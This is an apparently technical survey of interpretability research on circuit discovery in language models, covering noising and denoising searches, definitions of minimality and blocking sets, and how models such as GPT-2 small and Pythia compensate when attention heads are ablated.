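The combined circuits were more complete than the noising circuits on all three tasks. Most of the gain in the table comes from denoising, which does nearly as well alone. Some of the differences are small compared with the reported uncertainty of about 0.1. At 100 edges, for example, combining the two directions raised ACDC's score only from 0.62 to 0.64, while EAP's rose from 0.51 to 0.74. EAP's large gain makes sense because it should miss OR gates entirely with noising alone.

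The combined circuits also did better on the older test of Wang and colleagues, which removes the same set K of components from the circuit and the model. With 30 random sets of two to five components, the average incompleteness score (lower is better) was 0.3 for the combined method and between 1.2 and 1.6 for the three original methods, a much wider gap than those in the table.

A more complete circuit could help remove unwanted behaviour. In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues found circuits for a set of harmful responses and removed those circuits from the model. Accuracy on those responses fell from 93 per cent to about 30 per cent with circuits from EAP or Edge Pruning, and to 13 per cent with the combined method.

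If the choice at each OR gate is arbitrary under noising, the resulting circuits should vary more from run to run. To test this, Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed (the Hamming distance). Adding denoising reduced the average distance for every method, task and circuit size. For circuits of 5,000 edges on indirect object identification, it fell by 127 edges for ACDC, 14.5 for EAP and 509.5 for Edge Pruning.

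EAP's small reduction fits the theory, because a method that keeps no OR edges involves no arbitrary choice among them. But Chen and colleagues report only how much the distances between circuits fell, not the distances. Two circuits of 5,000 edges can differ by as many as 10,000 edges, so it is unclear what share of the variation disappeared.

### Which heads the OR gates join

Chen and colleagues also compared the gates that ACDC found with the classes of heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. The inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads of the same class. For example, several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head, and several S-inhibition heads fed one backup name mover. This supports the idea that OR edges are interchangeable, because the OR labels came only from patching results, without using information about what the heads do.

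AND gates mostly joined heads of different classes. For example, an induction head needed input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. This only partly matches the circuit of Wang and colleagues, in which duplicate-token heads feed the S-inhibition heads rather than the induction heads. ADDER gates often combined early layers with late ones, and they contributed the most to the output.

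The number of OR edges found in GPT-2 small depends heavily on the search method, so it is a poor measure of how much redundancy the model contains. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while Edge Pruning found mostly ADDER edges. Edge Pruning scores each edge by its individual effect, so it tends to prune edges whose effect on a gate is shared with other edges.

### Where the combined method falls short

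Adding denoising makes little difference to faithfulness. In their preprint, Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the combined circuits were not significantly more faithful than the noising circuits, which made it hard to show directly that they were better. The limitations section of the published version leaves this out, but the two are still about equal in its results, except for EAP, whose circuits became clearly more faithful.

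The theory predicts this, because a second OR edge adds nothing to faithfulness, whereas EAP starts with no OR edges and gains faithfulness from the first. Researchers who measure faithfulness therefore have little reason to adopt the combined method unless they also care about what happens when parts of the model are removed.

The labels are less reliable than the circuits. An ADDER edge should appear in both the noising circuit and the denoising circuit. But if the noising circuit has 100 edges and the denoising circuit only 60, some ADDER edges will be left out of the denoising circuit and look like AND edges. If the denoising circuit is larger, some will look like OR edges, and the model will seem more redundant than it is.

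Chen and colleagues tested how the relative sizes of the noising and denoising circuits affect the reliability of the labels. They fixed the noising circuit at 100 edges and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. The labels were most reliable when the two circuits were about the same size, with a best ratio between 1.03 and 1.12 to 1 across methods and tasks, so the researchers used equal sizes throughout.

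Equal sizes do not remove every error. With noising, ACDC keeps one input of each OR gate, and with denoising it keeps them all. The input that appears in both circuits then gets the ADDER label, even though it belongs to an OR gate. The three labels also don't cover other interactions, such as XOR, in which a component responds to either input alone but not to both together.

Nested gates cause a further problem. Suppose the output requires c together with either a or b. Noising a changes nothing because b is still intact, and denoising a changes nothing because c is still corrupted. The same is true of b, so testing one input at a time misses both a and b, whether by noising or denoising. A greedy search may still find them if it tests c first, and Chen and colleagues note that denoising can miss OR gates beneath AND gates because of the order of testing.

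The combined method can also miss dormant backups. Denoising restores a component only to its value in the normal run, and a dormant backup does very little in that run.

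## Does a stricter definition of minimality keep the backups?

Chen and colleagues kept redundant edges by changing how they searched for a circuit. Greedy searches often stop at circuits that are not truly minimal, which is a reason to consider a stricter definition of "minimal" as well. But a stricter definition never brings a redundant part back if keeping a part still depends on whether the circuit stays faithful without it. Backups survive when the definition instead depends on whether a part matters once other parts are removed.

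### Four definitions, from weak to strong

Hadad and colleagues give four definitions of minimality, all based on a faithfulness test that a circuit either passes or fails. For example, the test might require the circuit's logit difference to be within 0.5 of the full model's.

- A faithful circuit is quasi-minimal if it has at least one part whose removal makes it unfaithful.
- It is locally minimal if removing any single part makes it unfaithful.
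- It is subset-minimal if removing any group of parts, large or small, makes it unfaithful.
- It is cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit has fewer parts. This is the smallest faithful circuit.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate these with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six components feed an XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so two equal values cancel out.

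| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ |
| v₆ | x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0 |

In the full network, v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ adds nothing, so the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful only if it also outputs x₂ for every input.

| Definition | Circuit that meets it | Why it fails the next definition |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | all six components | v₆ can go without any effect |
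| Locally minimal | v₁, v₂, v₃ | v₂ and v₃ can go together |
| Subset-minimal | v₂, v₄ | v₁ alone is smaller |
| Cardinally minimal | v₁ | |

(Hadad and colleagues give v₁ to v₅ as their quasi-minimal example, but that circuit is also locally minimal, so the whole network shows the difference better.)

Subset-minimality and cardinal minimality can differ when a model has a short route and a long route to the same result. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives an example that uses input features instead of circuits. Its function is "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃", with all three equal to 1. Fixing x₁ guarantees the output, and so does fixing x₂ and x₃ together. Both explanations are subset-minimal, but only x₁ is cardinally minimal. If the three features were attention heads, only the single-head route would meet the stricter definition, and the two-head route would be left out.

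### Why none of them restores a redundant part

Suppose a network works whenever it has component E together with A, B or both. Its faithful circuits are {E, A}, {E, B} and {E, A, B}. The largest is quasi-minimal because removing E breaks it, but it is not locally minimal because removing A leaves {E, B}, which still works.

Any circuit that stays faithful without some part fails the local definition, and therefore the two stricter definitions. A circuit that meets any of these three definitions can contain A or B but not both, and it may contain the backup and omit the primary component. Quasi-minimality allows a circuit to keep both but doesn't require it.

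Some researchers exclude redundancy on purpose. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that fit formulas to data, introduces minimality to ensure that a circuit has no redundant components. Its test patches each component in turn and requires a large enough drop in performance every time, which amounts to local minimality.

A locally minimal circuit can still contain unnecessary components. In the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃}, the last two components only cancel each other, but removing either one alone leaves the other's effect uncancelled. Hadad and colleagues describe an infinite family of networks with such cancelling pairs, in which a search that removes one component at a time removes nothing. Testing components one at a time can therefore keep pairs that contribute nothing and discard components that could each perform the whole task alone.

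### Blocking sets

A blocking set is a set of components whose joint removal leaves no faithful circuit. In the network with E, A and B, {E} and {A, B} are blocking sets, but {A} is not.

Hadad and colleagues prove that blocking sets and faithful circuits determine each other if the faithfulness test is monotone, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

1. A faithful circuit contains at least one member of every blocking set. If it contained none, removing that blocking set would leave the circuit untouched and still faithful, which contradicts the definition.
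2. Now take any circuit C that contains at least one member of every blocking set. The components outside C cannot form a blocking set, because C contains none of them. Some faithful circuit therefore remains when they are removed, and it lies inside C. By monotonicity, C is faithful too.

A hitting set is a set that contains at least one member of every set on a list. The faithful circuits are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the blocking sets, and the smallest faithful circuit is the minimum hitting set.

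If either A or B is enough on its own, the only blocking set is {A, B}. A circuit needs only one member to hit that set, so the smallest circuit is {A} or {B} and leaves out the other component. The table compares this kind of redundancy with a network that has none, and lists only blocking sets with no surplus members.

| The network needs | Blocking sets | Smallest circuit |
|---|---|---|
| E and A | {E}, {A} | {E, A} |
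| E, and either A or B | {E}, {A, B} | {E, A} or {E, B} |

Reporting only {E, A} does not distinguish the two networks, but listing their blocking sets does. Such a list would reveal dormant backups as well as parallel redundancy, because a blocking set depends on whether the behaviour survives a removal, not on which parts were active beforehand. The whole list is necessary because the smallest blocking set in the second network is {E}, which does not include B.

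Hadad and colleagues use the duality to find the smallest circuit without testing every possible one. Their algorithm removes each component on its own, then each pair, and so on, and records which removals break the behaviour. It then computes a minimum hitting set of the recorded sets. This hitting set is never larger than the smallest faithful circuit, so if it passes the faithfulness test, it is the smallest.

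The experiments used small vision networks and blocking sets of at most three components. The networks classified handwritten digits, small photographs or traffic signs, or processed images for guiding aircraft on the ground. In some runs, the greedy search had already found a circuit as small as the lower bound.

The same limit of three would miss the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers barely affects the model, so a blocking set that exposes their backups must include more than three heads. Together, the name movers and their backups total eleven heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which can form about 487,000 sets of three and about 9 quadrillion sets of eleven.

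### When adding a part makes the circuit worse

The duality depends on the test being monotone. Monotonicity also guarantees that a single greedy pass ends at a subset-minimal circuit, whereas even repeated passes guarantee only local minimality if the test isn't monotone.

The XOR network is not monotone. The circuit {v₁} is faithful, but adding v₂ gives x₂ ⊕ x₁, which is wrong for half the inputs. Removing v₂ from the full network also breaks it, even though v₁, which works alone, is still there. So when removing parts breaks a network, those parts do not necessarily form a blocking set.

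Hadad and colleagues designed a test to be monotone. It requires the circuit to match the model over a whole region of inputs, whatever values the parts outside the circuit take within an allowed range. The range must include every value those parts produce on the tested inputs. Adding a part to the circuit then only fixes that part at a value the test already allowed, so the addition can't cause a new failure.

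This guarantee needs strong assumptions. Any values the parts can take separately must also be able to occur together, which is unlikely for heads that read the same residual stream. The proof also assumes that each part of the circuit keeps the value it has in the intact model. A dormant backup changes its output when a primary component is removed, so the proof does not clearly cover it.

The test also takes a lot of computation, because it requires software that proves properties of a network instead of sampling its behaviour. For the digit network, finding a circuit that provably matches the model across a region of inputs took about ten minutes, while sampling took a third of a second. The proven circuits averaged 15.8 neurons and the sampled ones 12.6, but only 19 per cent of the sampled circuits matched the model throughout the region. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current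 verification tools are too limited for state-of-the-art models.

Language-model researchers usually require only a small faithfulness gap. Heads that write against the answer probably make this test non-monotone. Hadad and colleagues do not discuss such heads, so this is an inference, but the figures for GPT-2 small support it. The naive circuit lies inside the 26-head circuit and has a smaller faithfulness gap (0.1 compared with 0.46). If the test allows a gap of up to 0.2, the naive circuit passes, but adding the other 13 heads, which include the two negative name movers, makes it fail.

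The problem occurs in more than one task. Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads that suppress whichever label the model saw last, and removing them nearly tripled the model's preference for the right label. If a circuit already matches the model without these heads, adding them could make the match worse.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern for sentences whose opening words mislead the reader. One circuit's logit difference was about three and a half times the full model's. The ratio approached 1 as the researchers included more parts, but not steadily.

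When the test is not monotone, only the first step of the duality argument holds. Every faithful circuit still hits every blocking set, but a circuit that hits them all can be unfaithful. The size of the minimum hitting set is therefore only a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit.

### Asking whether a part matters after a knockout

The more lenient criterion of Wang and colleagues tests a part v of the circuit C after the removal of some other set K. The minimality score is

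|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

and v passes if the score is large for at least one K, which can differ from part to part.

The parallel circuits C₁ and C₂ from the earlier example each score 3 alone, and they also score 3 together. Within each circuit, every part depends on the part before it, so losing any part reduces that circuit's score to 0. Let C be both circuits together, and let v be a part of C₁.

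- If K is empty, removing v breaks C₁, but C₂ still gives a score of 3. The minimality score is |3 − 3| = 0.
- If K is C₂, the circuit without K is C₁, which scores 3. Removing v as well reduces this to 0. The minimality score is |0 − 3| = 3.

Every part of C₁ therefore passes, and so does every part of C₂, by the same argument with the circuits swapped. Local minimality would reject every part of both circuits, because it in effect allows only the empty K.

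All 26 heads in the circuit for indirect object identification passed the minimality test, each with a score of at least 1 per cent of the model's original logit difference. For most heads, Wang and colleagues set K to the other heads in the same class. For example, after the other three S-inhibition heads were removed, removing head 8.10 lowered the circuit's score from 1.01 to 0.24.

The backups needed a more careful choice of K. For six of them, Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers first and then the backups one after another, so each head was tested in a more damaged circuit than the one before. For the other two, 9.0 and 11.9, K contained all the other name movers, backups and negative heads.

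| Backup head | Circuit's score before removal | After removal | Minimality score, as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 6% |
| 10.6 | 1.88 | 1.65 | 6% |
| 10.2 | 1.65 | 1.49 | 4% |
| 10.1 | 1.49 | 1.37 | 3% |
| 11.2 | 1.37 | 0.95 | 12% |
| 9.7 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 4% |
| 9.0 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |
| 11.9 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Head 11.2 has the largest score, although in the undamaged model it mostly copied the wrong name. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 only just pass. The one per cent threshold is easy to meet because each head has 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible choices of K and needs to pass for only one of them.

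The minimality score also counts changes in either direction. The third name mover, 9.6, passed because removing it after 9.9 and 10.0 raised the circuit's own score from 1.91 to 2.11.

The criterion can still remove heads. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) applied it to a circuit that tracks which object is where in a text. The researchers began with 90 heads and dropped those that contributed less than 1 per cent after K was removed. The remaining 72 heads recovered the full performance of the language model Llama-7B.

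Niels and Iván, two participants in a research training programme, point out a weakness in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*. Suppose that head A can do a task alone, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel. Removing only one of these nodes throws off the sum, so all three parts pass Wang and colleagues' test even though A is enough. Niels and Iván argue that the test should cover groups of parts as well as single ones. This would exclude the cancelling pair, since removing both nodes never changes the score, whichever other parts are also removed. It would still keep a primary component and its backup, because removing both breaks the behaviour and each matters when the other is gone.

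The minimality criterion of Wang and colleagues allows a circuit to include a backup but doesn't require it. Niels and Iván also consider a network that needs A together with either B₁ or B₂, where B₁ normally suppresses B₂. The circuits {A, B₁}, {A, B₂} and {A, B₁, B₂} are all faithful and all minimal by this criterion, but only the largest is complete. Researchers therefore have to look for the backup only if they also require completeness.

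### A statistical test of the same circuit

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) returned to testing parts one at a time, but replaced the fixed threshold with a statistical test of whether removing an edge from the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant one.

1. Add a random path from input to output to the circuit, which makes an "inflated" circuit.
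2. Remove one of the new edges and measure how much the score changes. Repeating this shows how much change to expect from edges that presumably do nothing useful.
3. Remove an edge of the original circuit and compare the change with that distribution.

An edge counts as unnecessary if the test rejects, at the 5 per cent level, the hypothesis that removing it matters more than at least 90 per cent of the random removals. The threshold is stricter when the researchers test many edges. They tested the indirect-object circuit using 10,000 random edges, and it failed because it contains unnecessary edges. About 20 per cent of its edges could be removed with little effect on faithfulness, as could about half of those in the circuit for completing years.

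This does not contradict the result of Wang and colleagues. Shi and colleagues removed edges instead of heads and left the rest of the circuit in place, which corresponds to an empty K. An edge that matters only after the name movers are removed would look unnecessary in their test.

The indirect-object circuit also failed the other two strict tests. One requires the circuit and the full model to outscore each other about equally often. The other removes the circuit and requires the remaining model's performance to be statistically independent of the intact model's. Failing this second test means that some information about the task remains outside the circuit, so the circuit is too small by this standard, even though it is too large by another.

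The circuit did pass two less strict tests. It was more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent as many edges as the whole model, and removing it did more damage than removing random circuits of its own size. Shi and colleagues warn against relying on damage alone, because removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when they replaced the missing values with values from altered prompts.

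The faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit also rose and fell as Shi and colleagues removed more edges. They mention the negative heads as an example of the complexity behind these changes, which directly supports the inference about monotonicity.

### How hard the stricter definitions are to meet

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how the computation needed to find circuits grows with the size of the network. They studied multilayer perceptrons, the kind of network used in a transformer's MLP layers, and treated each neuron as a part.

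Deciding whether a network has a faithful circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete, even for a single input. All known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. Requiring the circuit to be faithful on all possible inputs makes the problem harder still. Keeping the network shallow does not help, and several kinds of efficient approximation have also been ruled out.

A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find. If neurons are removed from a list in order, the circuit is faithful at the start and unfaithful by the end, so removing one of them must break it. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a neuron in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The result is a faithful circuit in which one neuron is known to be essential and the others may be essential, redundant or useless. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding circuits of this kind but unlikely to find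 truly minimal ones.

Adolfi and colleagues also studied redundancy directly by defining a "necessary circuit" as a set of neurons that shares at least one member with every faithful circuit, which makes it a blocking set. Finding one of limited size is also intractable in general. These are worst-case results, and a trained network could have structure that makes the search easier, although they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

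Checking a small group of suspected components is more practical. Adolfi and colleagues ask whether a behaviour survives the removal of any k members of a chosen group, and show that the difficulty depends mainly on the size of the group, not the size of the network. The three name movers and eight backups have 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible subsets, so a researcher who already suspects those eleven heads can test every subset.

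## What happens inside the model when a main component is removed?

Testing every subset of the name movers and their backups would show which combinations break the behaviour, but not how the model keeps producing "Mary" after the name movers are removed. Later parts of a model can restore an output in several ways, only some of which involve a spare component that a small circuit has left out.

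### Direct and total effects

An attention head affects the model's output directly, by contributing to the final scores through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later components compute. The direct effect is the change in the output when researchers replace the head's contribution and hold every other component at its normal value. The total effect is the change when later components can respond, as in an ordinary ablation.

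One would expect the total effect to be the larger of the two, because ablating a head removes its own contribution and may also spoil the input to later components. If the total effect is smaller, something later in the model has made up part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

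Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word. Ablating it changes its direct effect by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

A small total effect does not prove that the model has a backup. *The Hydra Effect* illustrates this with two toy networks in which a component x copies the input u, and the output is x plus a later component's contribution.

- In the first network, the later component always adds −x. The output is 0 whether or not x is working.
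- In the second, the later component adds nothing while x is working, and adds u when x is missing. The output is u either way.

Removing x doesn't change the output of either network. In the first, x never had any net influence on the output, while in the second, x was fully responsible for it until another component replaced x.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such compensation in a 32-layer Chinchilla-family model with about 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball). They ablated one attention layer at a time, replacing its output at the last word of the prompt with its outputs on 15 other prompts. Then they tracked the logit of the word the intact model had ranked first.

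"The Hydra Effect" gives an example in which attention layer 18 was knocked out. Attention layer 20 then contributed far more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Many of the late MLP layers had been lowering the score of the top word in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

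Across the dataset, direct and total effects were only weakly correlated except in the late layers, and the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where later changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

The compensation was also very regular at some layers. At layer 23, a linear fit to the layer's direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variation in compensation, which shows that the response was predictable but not how large it was. Nearly all of the response at that depth came from weaker suppression by MLP layers, and very little came from other attention layers. Later attention layers contributed more when the ablated layer was earlier in the network.

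Since the study ablated whole layers, its results can't show whether particular heads act as backups. They also don't show whether layer 20 restores only the lost score or also the information layer 18 would have passed to later layers.

### Was dropout the cause?

Dropout is not necessary for self-repair, since the Chinchilla model shows self-repair and was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conclude that this disproves Wang and colleagues' guess that dropout produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small. But dropout could still have increased the number of backups in that model, which is plausible because training a network with parts missing could favor backups.

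Some evidence suggests that dropout encourages redundancy. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained very small networks on several tasks at once and found that dropout reduced the number of distinct features they represented by up to half. The proposed explanation is that each feature must be spread across several neurons to survive dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair for name mover head 9.9 grew as the model was fine-tuned on the indirect-object task. The researchers suspect that dropout and a growing number of backup heads caused this, but they tested neither.

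A direct test would compare the backups in models that differ only in dropout, and suitable models exist. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, with dropout rates of 0, 10 and 30 per cent. The versions without dropout performed best. The study also measured how easily the models could be edited, but did not test for backup heads.

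### Suppressing heads have less to suppress

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines what one of GPT-2 small's negative name movers, head 10.7, does in ordinary text, to explain why these heads work against the right answer. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to a word when the model is about to repeat it and lowers that word's score, which here makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions for web text remained.

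Copy suppression produces self-repair without a backup component. In the indirect-object task, the name movers promote "Mary" and the negative heads suppress it. Without the name movers, the negative heads have no strong prediction to suppress, so they suppress "Mary" less. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the name movers' input to the negative heads with values from sentences containing three unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John".

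To find out how much of the repair this explains, they ablated name movers and added up the resulting changes in the direct effects of all the later heads. The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the total, and the remaining heads, including the backup name movers, accounted for the rest.

The backup heads respond in the opposite way. They attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so when the name movers are removed, they attend more to "Mary" and copy it. The cause of this change is unclear, because removing only the most obvious candidate, the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score of "Mary", made little difference to most of the backup heads.

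Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the same task in Pythia models and also found that the trigger for compensation is not simple. When they ablated the heads that retrieve the right name, other heads compensated. But when they removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input to those compensating heads, leaving it in place for the rest of the model, the heads did not compensate. They therefore seem to respond to wider changes in the model, not just to the loss of the retrieval heads' output.

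### Neurons that stop erasing

Some MLP neurons partly cancel what earlier components have written. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

This case resembles the first toy network more than the second. The ablation correctly measures the head's net influence in the intact model as 0.3. The direct effect is misleading here because it leaves out the subtraction that always follows.

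A few neurons account for much of this repair on any one prompt. Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 in Llama-7B, an open model from Meta with 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer. In more than 40 per cent of the cases they examined, a single neuron in the final layer made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. But the neurons that matter most vary from prompt to prompt. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in opposite directions, and their effects largely cancelled out.

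Cancelling of this kind is common in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, and the reversal grew when the earlier layer wrote more strongly. Ablating a layer in such a model should therefore remove some of the correction that follows it. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and suggest that dropout might be the reason. If so, dropout would discourage one source of self-repair even if it encourages others.

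### Rescaling before the output

Just before a model computes its logits, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, because the head was adding to a prediction that other components also supported. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, so everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

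For a head in the last layer, with nothing after it except LayerNorm, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right word has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its behaviour.

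The size of this effect depends on the type of ablation. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91 per cent of tokens when the head's output was replaced with its output on other text, on 99 per cent with mean ablation, and on every token with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the score of the right word, even though the head had been raising that score.

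Rushing and Nanda put the LayerNorm share at around 30 per cent. They sometimes describe this as a share of self-repair, but their calculation gives a share of the head's direct effect. Before averaging, they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100 per cent because the raw values were too extreme to interpret. They treat the result as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

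### How much does the model recover?

Rushing and Nanda wanted to find out whether self-repair also happens outside narrow tasks. They ablated individual heads in models including several sizes of Pythia, two sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-7B. For most models they used a million tokens of The Pile, the text Pythia was trained on. To study each head when it was useful, they focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

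Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial on average and very uneven. When a single head was removed, the model might recover none of the loss on one word and more than all of it on another, which means it did better without the head. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, there was no clear relationship between how much the head contributed and how much the model lost without it.

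Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring for circuit research that the repair is only partial. A search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when ablation understates their effect. This is less reassuring for narrow tasks, where repair can be almost complete, as it was when researchers knocked out GPT-2 small's name movers.

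Gupta and colleagues separated the mechanisms on the indirect-object task. They first added up the direct contributions of the retrieval heads they were about to ablate, which gives the loss to expect if nothing else changes. They then split the difference between this and the actual loss:

actual loss = expected loss − reduced suppression − response of other components − rescaling

Ablating ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, produced 0.97 logits of repair. Other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, reduced copy suppression 0.32, and rescaling 0.14.

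The mix varied widely between sizes of Pythia. The table gives results in logits for three of the six sizes tested, with the ablations adjusted to make the expected loss similar. A negative actual loss means the model favoured the right name slightly more after the ablation than before it.

| | 410 million parameters | 1 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
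| Reduced suppression | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Other heads | 0.17 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| MLP layers | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Rescaling | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Actual loss | −0.07 | −0.23 | 0.58 |

The smallest model recovered mainly because its suppressing heads suppressed less. The billion-parameter model recovered through other heads, one of which supplied at least 90 per cent of their positive response. In the largest model, the output fell by about two thirds of the expected amount.

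The largest model still had heads that responded to the removal. When Gupta and colleagues held 34 of them at their normal outputs, the loss grew by 0.30 logits, much more than the net 0.07 that all the other heads supplied. This may be because some heads compensate while others increase the loss, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this.

Large models can partly repair themselves. Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter version recovered about a third of the expected loss on this task, while the Chinchilla model of similar size recovered about 70 per cent at its middle layers on factual recall. The two studies differ in the task, the measure and whether they removed heads or whole layers, so either figure could be unusual.

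### How training produces compensation

A model never loses a component in normal use, so it is puzzling that it can keep working when one is removed. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that components sometimes break during training, a kind of "natural dropout", and that this would favour networks that can work without them. They offer no evidence for this yet.

Rushing and Nanda consider a different idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer adjusts a draft of the answer in the residual stream to improve it. In this account, several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it also leaves a signal that the job is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing, so a later head does the job instead.

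The name movers fit this hypothesis fairly well. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started moving names. They also move names in some ordinary text. But induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to have replacements, and the S-inhibition heads belong to a longer chain of steps that later layers could not easily repeat. The hypothesis may therefore describe only some of what a model does.

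Compensation could also be a side effect of heads that form for another reason. McDougall and colleagues suggested that negative heads might form to limit crude copying that develops earlier in training, and proposed checking copies of a model saved at different stages of training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports a similar check on Pythia. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one only 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, while the head that would later suppress it put less than 1 per cent of its attention on that name.

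Dahiya and Blondin then gave this head its fully trained parameters without changing the rest of the early model. In three sizes of Pythia, this produced 35 to 68 per cent of the improvement in logit difference that the rest of training would bring. So copying came first and suppression later, as the theory predicts. But this head lowers the wrong name, while head 10.7 lowers the right one in this task, and the two may have formed for different reasons.

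Gupta and colleagues suggest that suppression develops to correct overshooting. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name over the wrong one peaks before the last layer and then falls. In the two largest it does not, which would explain why the 12-billion-parameter model has much weaker suppression than the smallest model, and so has little to release. Overshooting and suppression also tended to rise and fall together during training, though this is only a correlation. The overshoot disappears if the right name's score is compared with the average score over the whole vocabulary instead of with the wrong name's score.

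Some redundancy may serve no purpose. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified one-layer model in which heads take on their roles in stages. Training can leave surplus heads that add noise to the output unless the attention mechanism suppresses them. The model is too simple to establish how backups arise in GPT-2, but it shows that surplus heads don't necessarily exist for protection.

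### Which of these could a circuit include?

Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation can put a model in an internal state that no text would produce, and that this may accidentally cause some of the apparent repair. But milder damage gives similar results. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. They deliberately rounded the weights poorly, which did more damage than normal compression, but the heads kept working.

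Backup heads are separate components that a circuit can include. Gong and colleagues found that these heads stand out once the name movers are removed.

Copy-suppressing heads also contribute to the repair, and they are active even before a component is removed. The 26-head circuit for indirect objects includes the two heads responsible for this share of the repair. The 13-head version leaves them out, so it omits part of what the intact model does as well as part of the repair.

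Erasing neurons are active in normal runs too, but a short list of them would be hard to write because the neurons that erase vary from prompt to prompt. Erasure could also have affected Wang and colleagues' results without appearing in their circuit, since the MLP layers kept running.

LayerNorm rescales the residual stream in every run, so it is not a spare component. It gives the stream an extra boost only because the ablation has made the stream smaller. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the scaling factor at its normal value during an ablation, which removes LayerNorm's part of the repair and leaves only the part done by heads and neurons.

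## Does a task have one smallest circuit or many?

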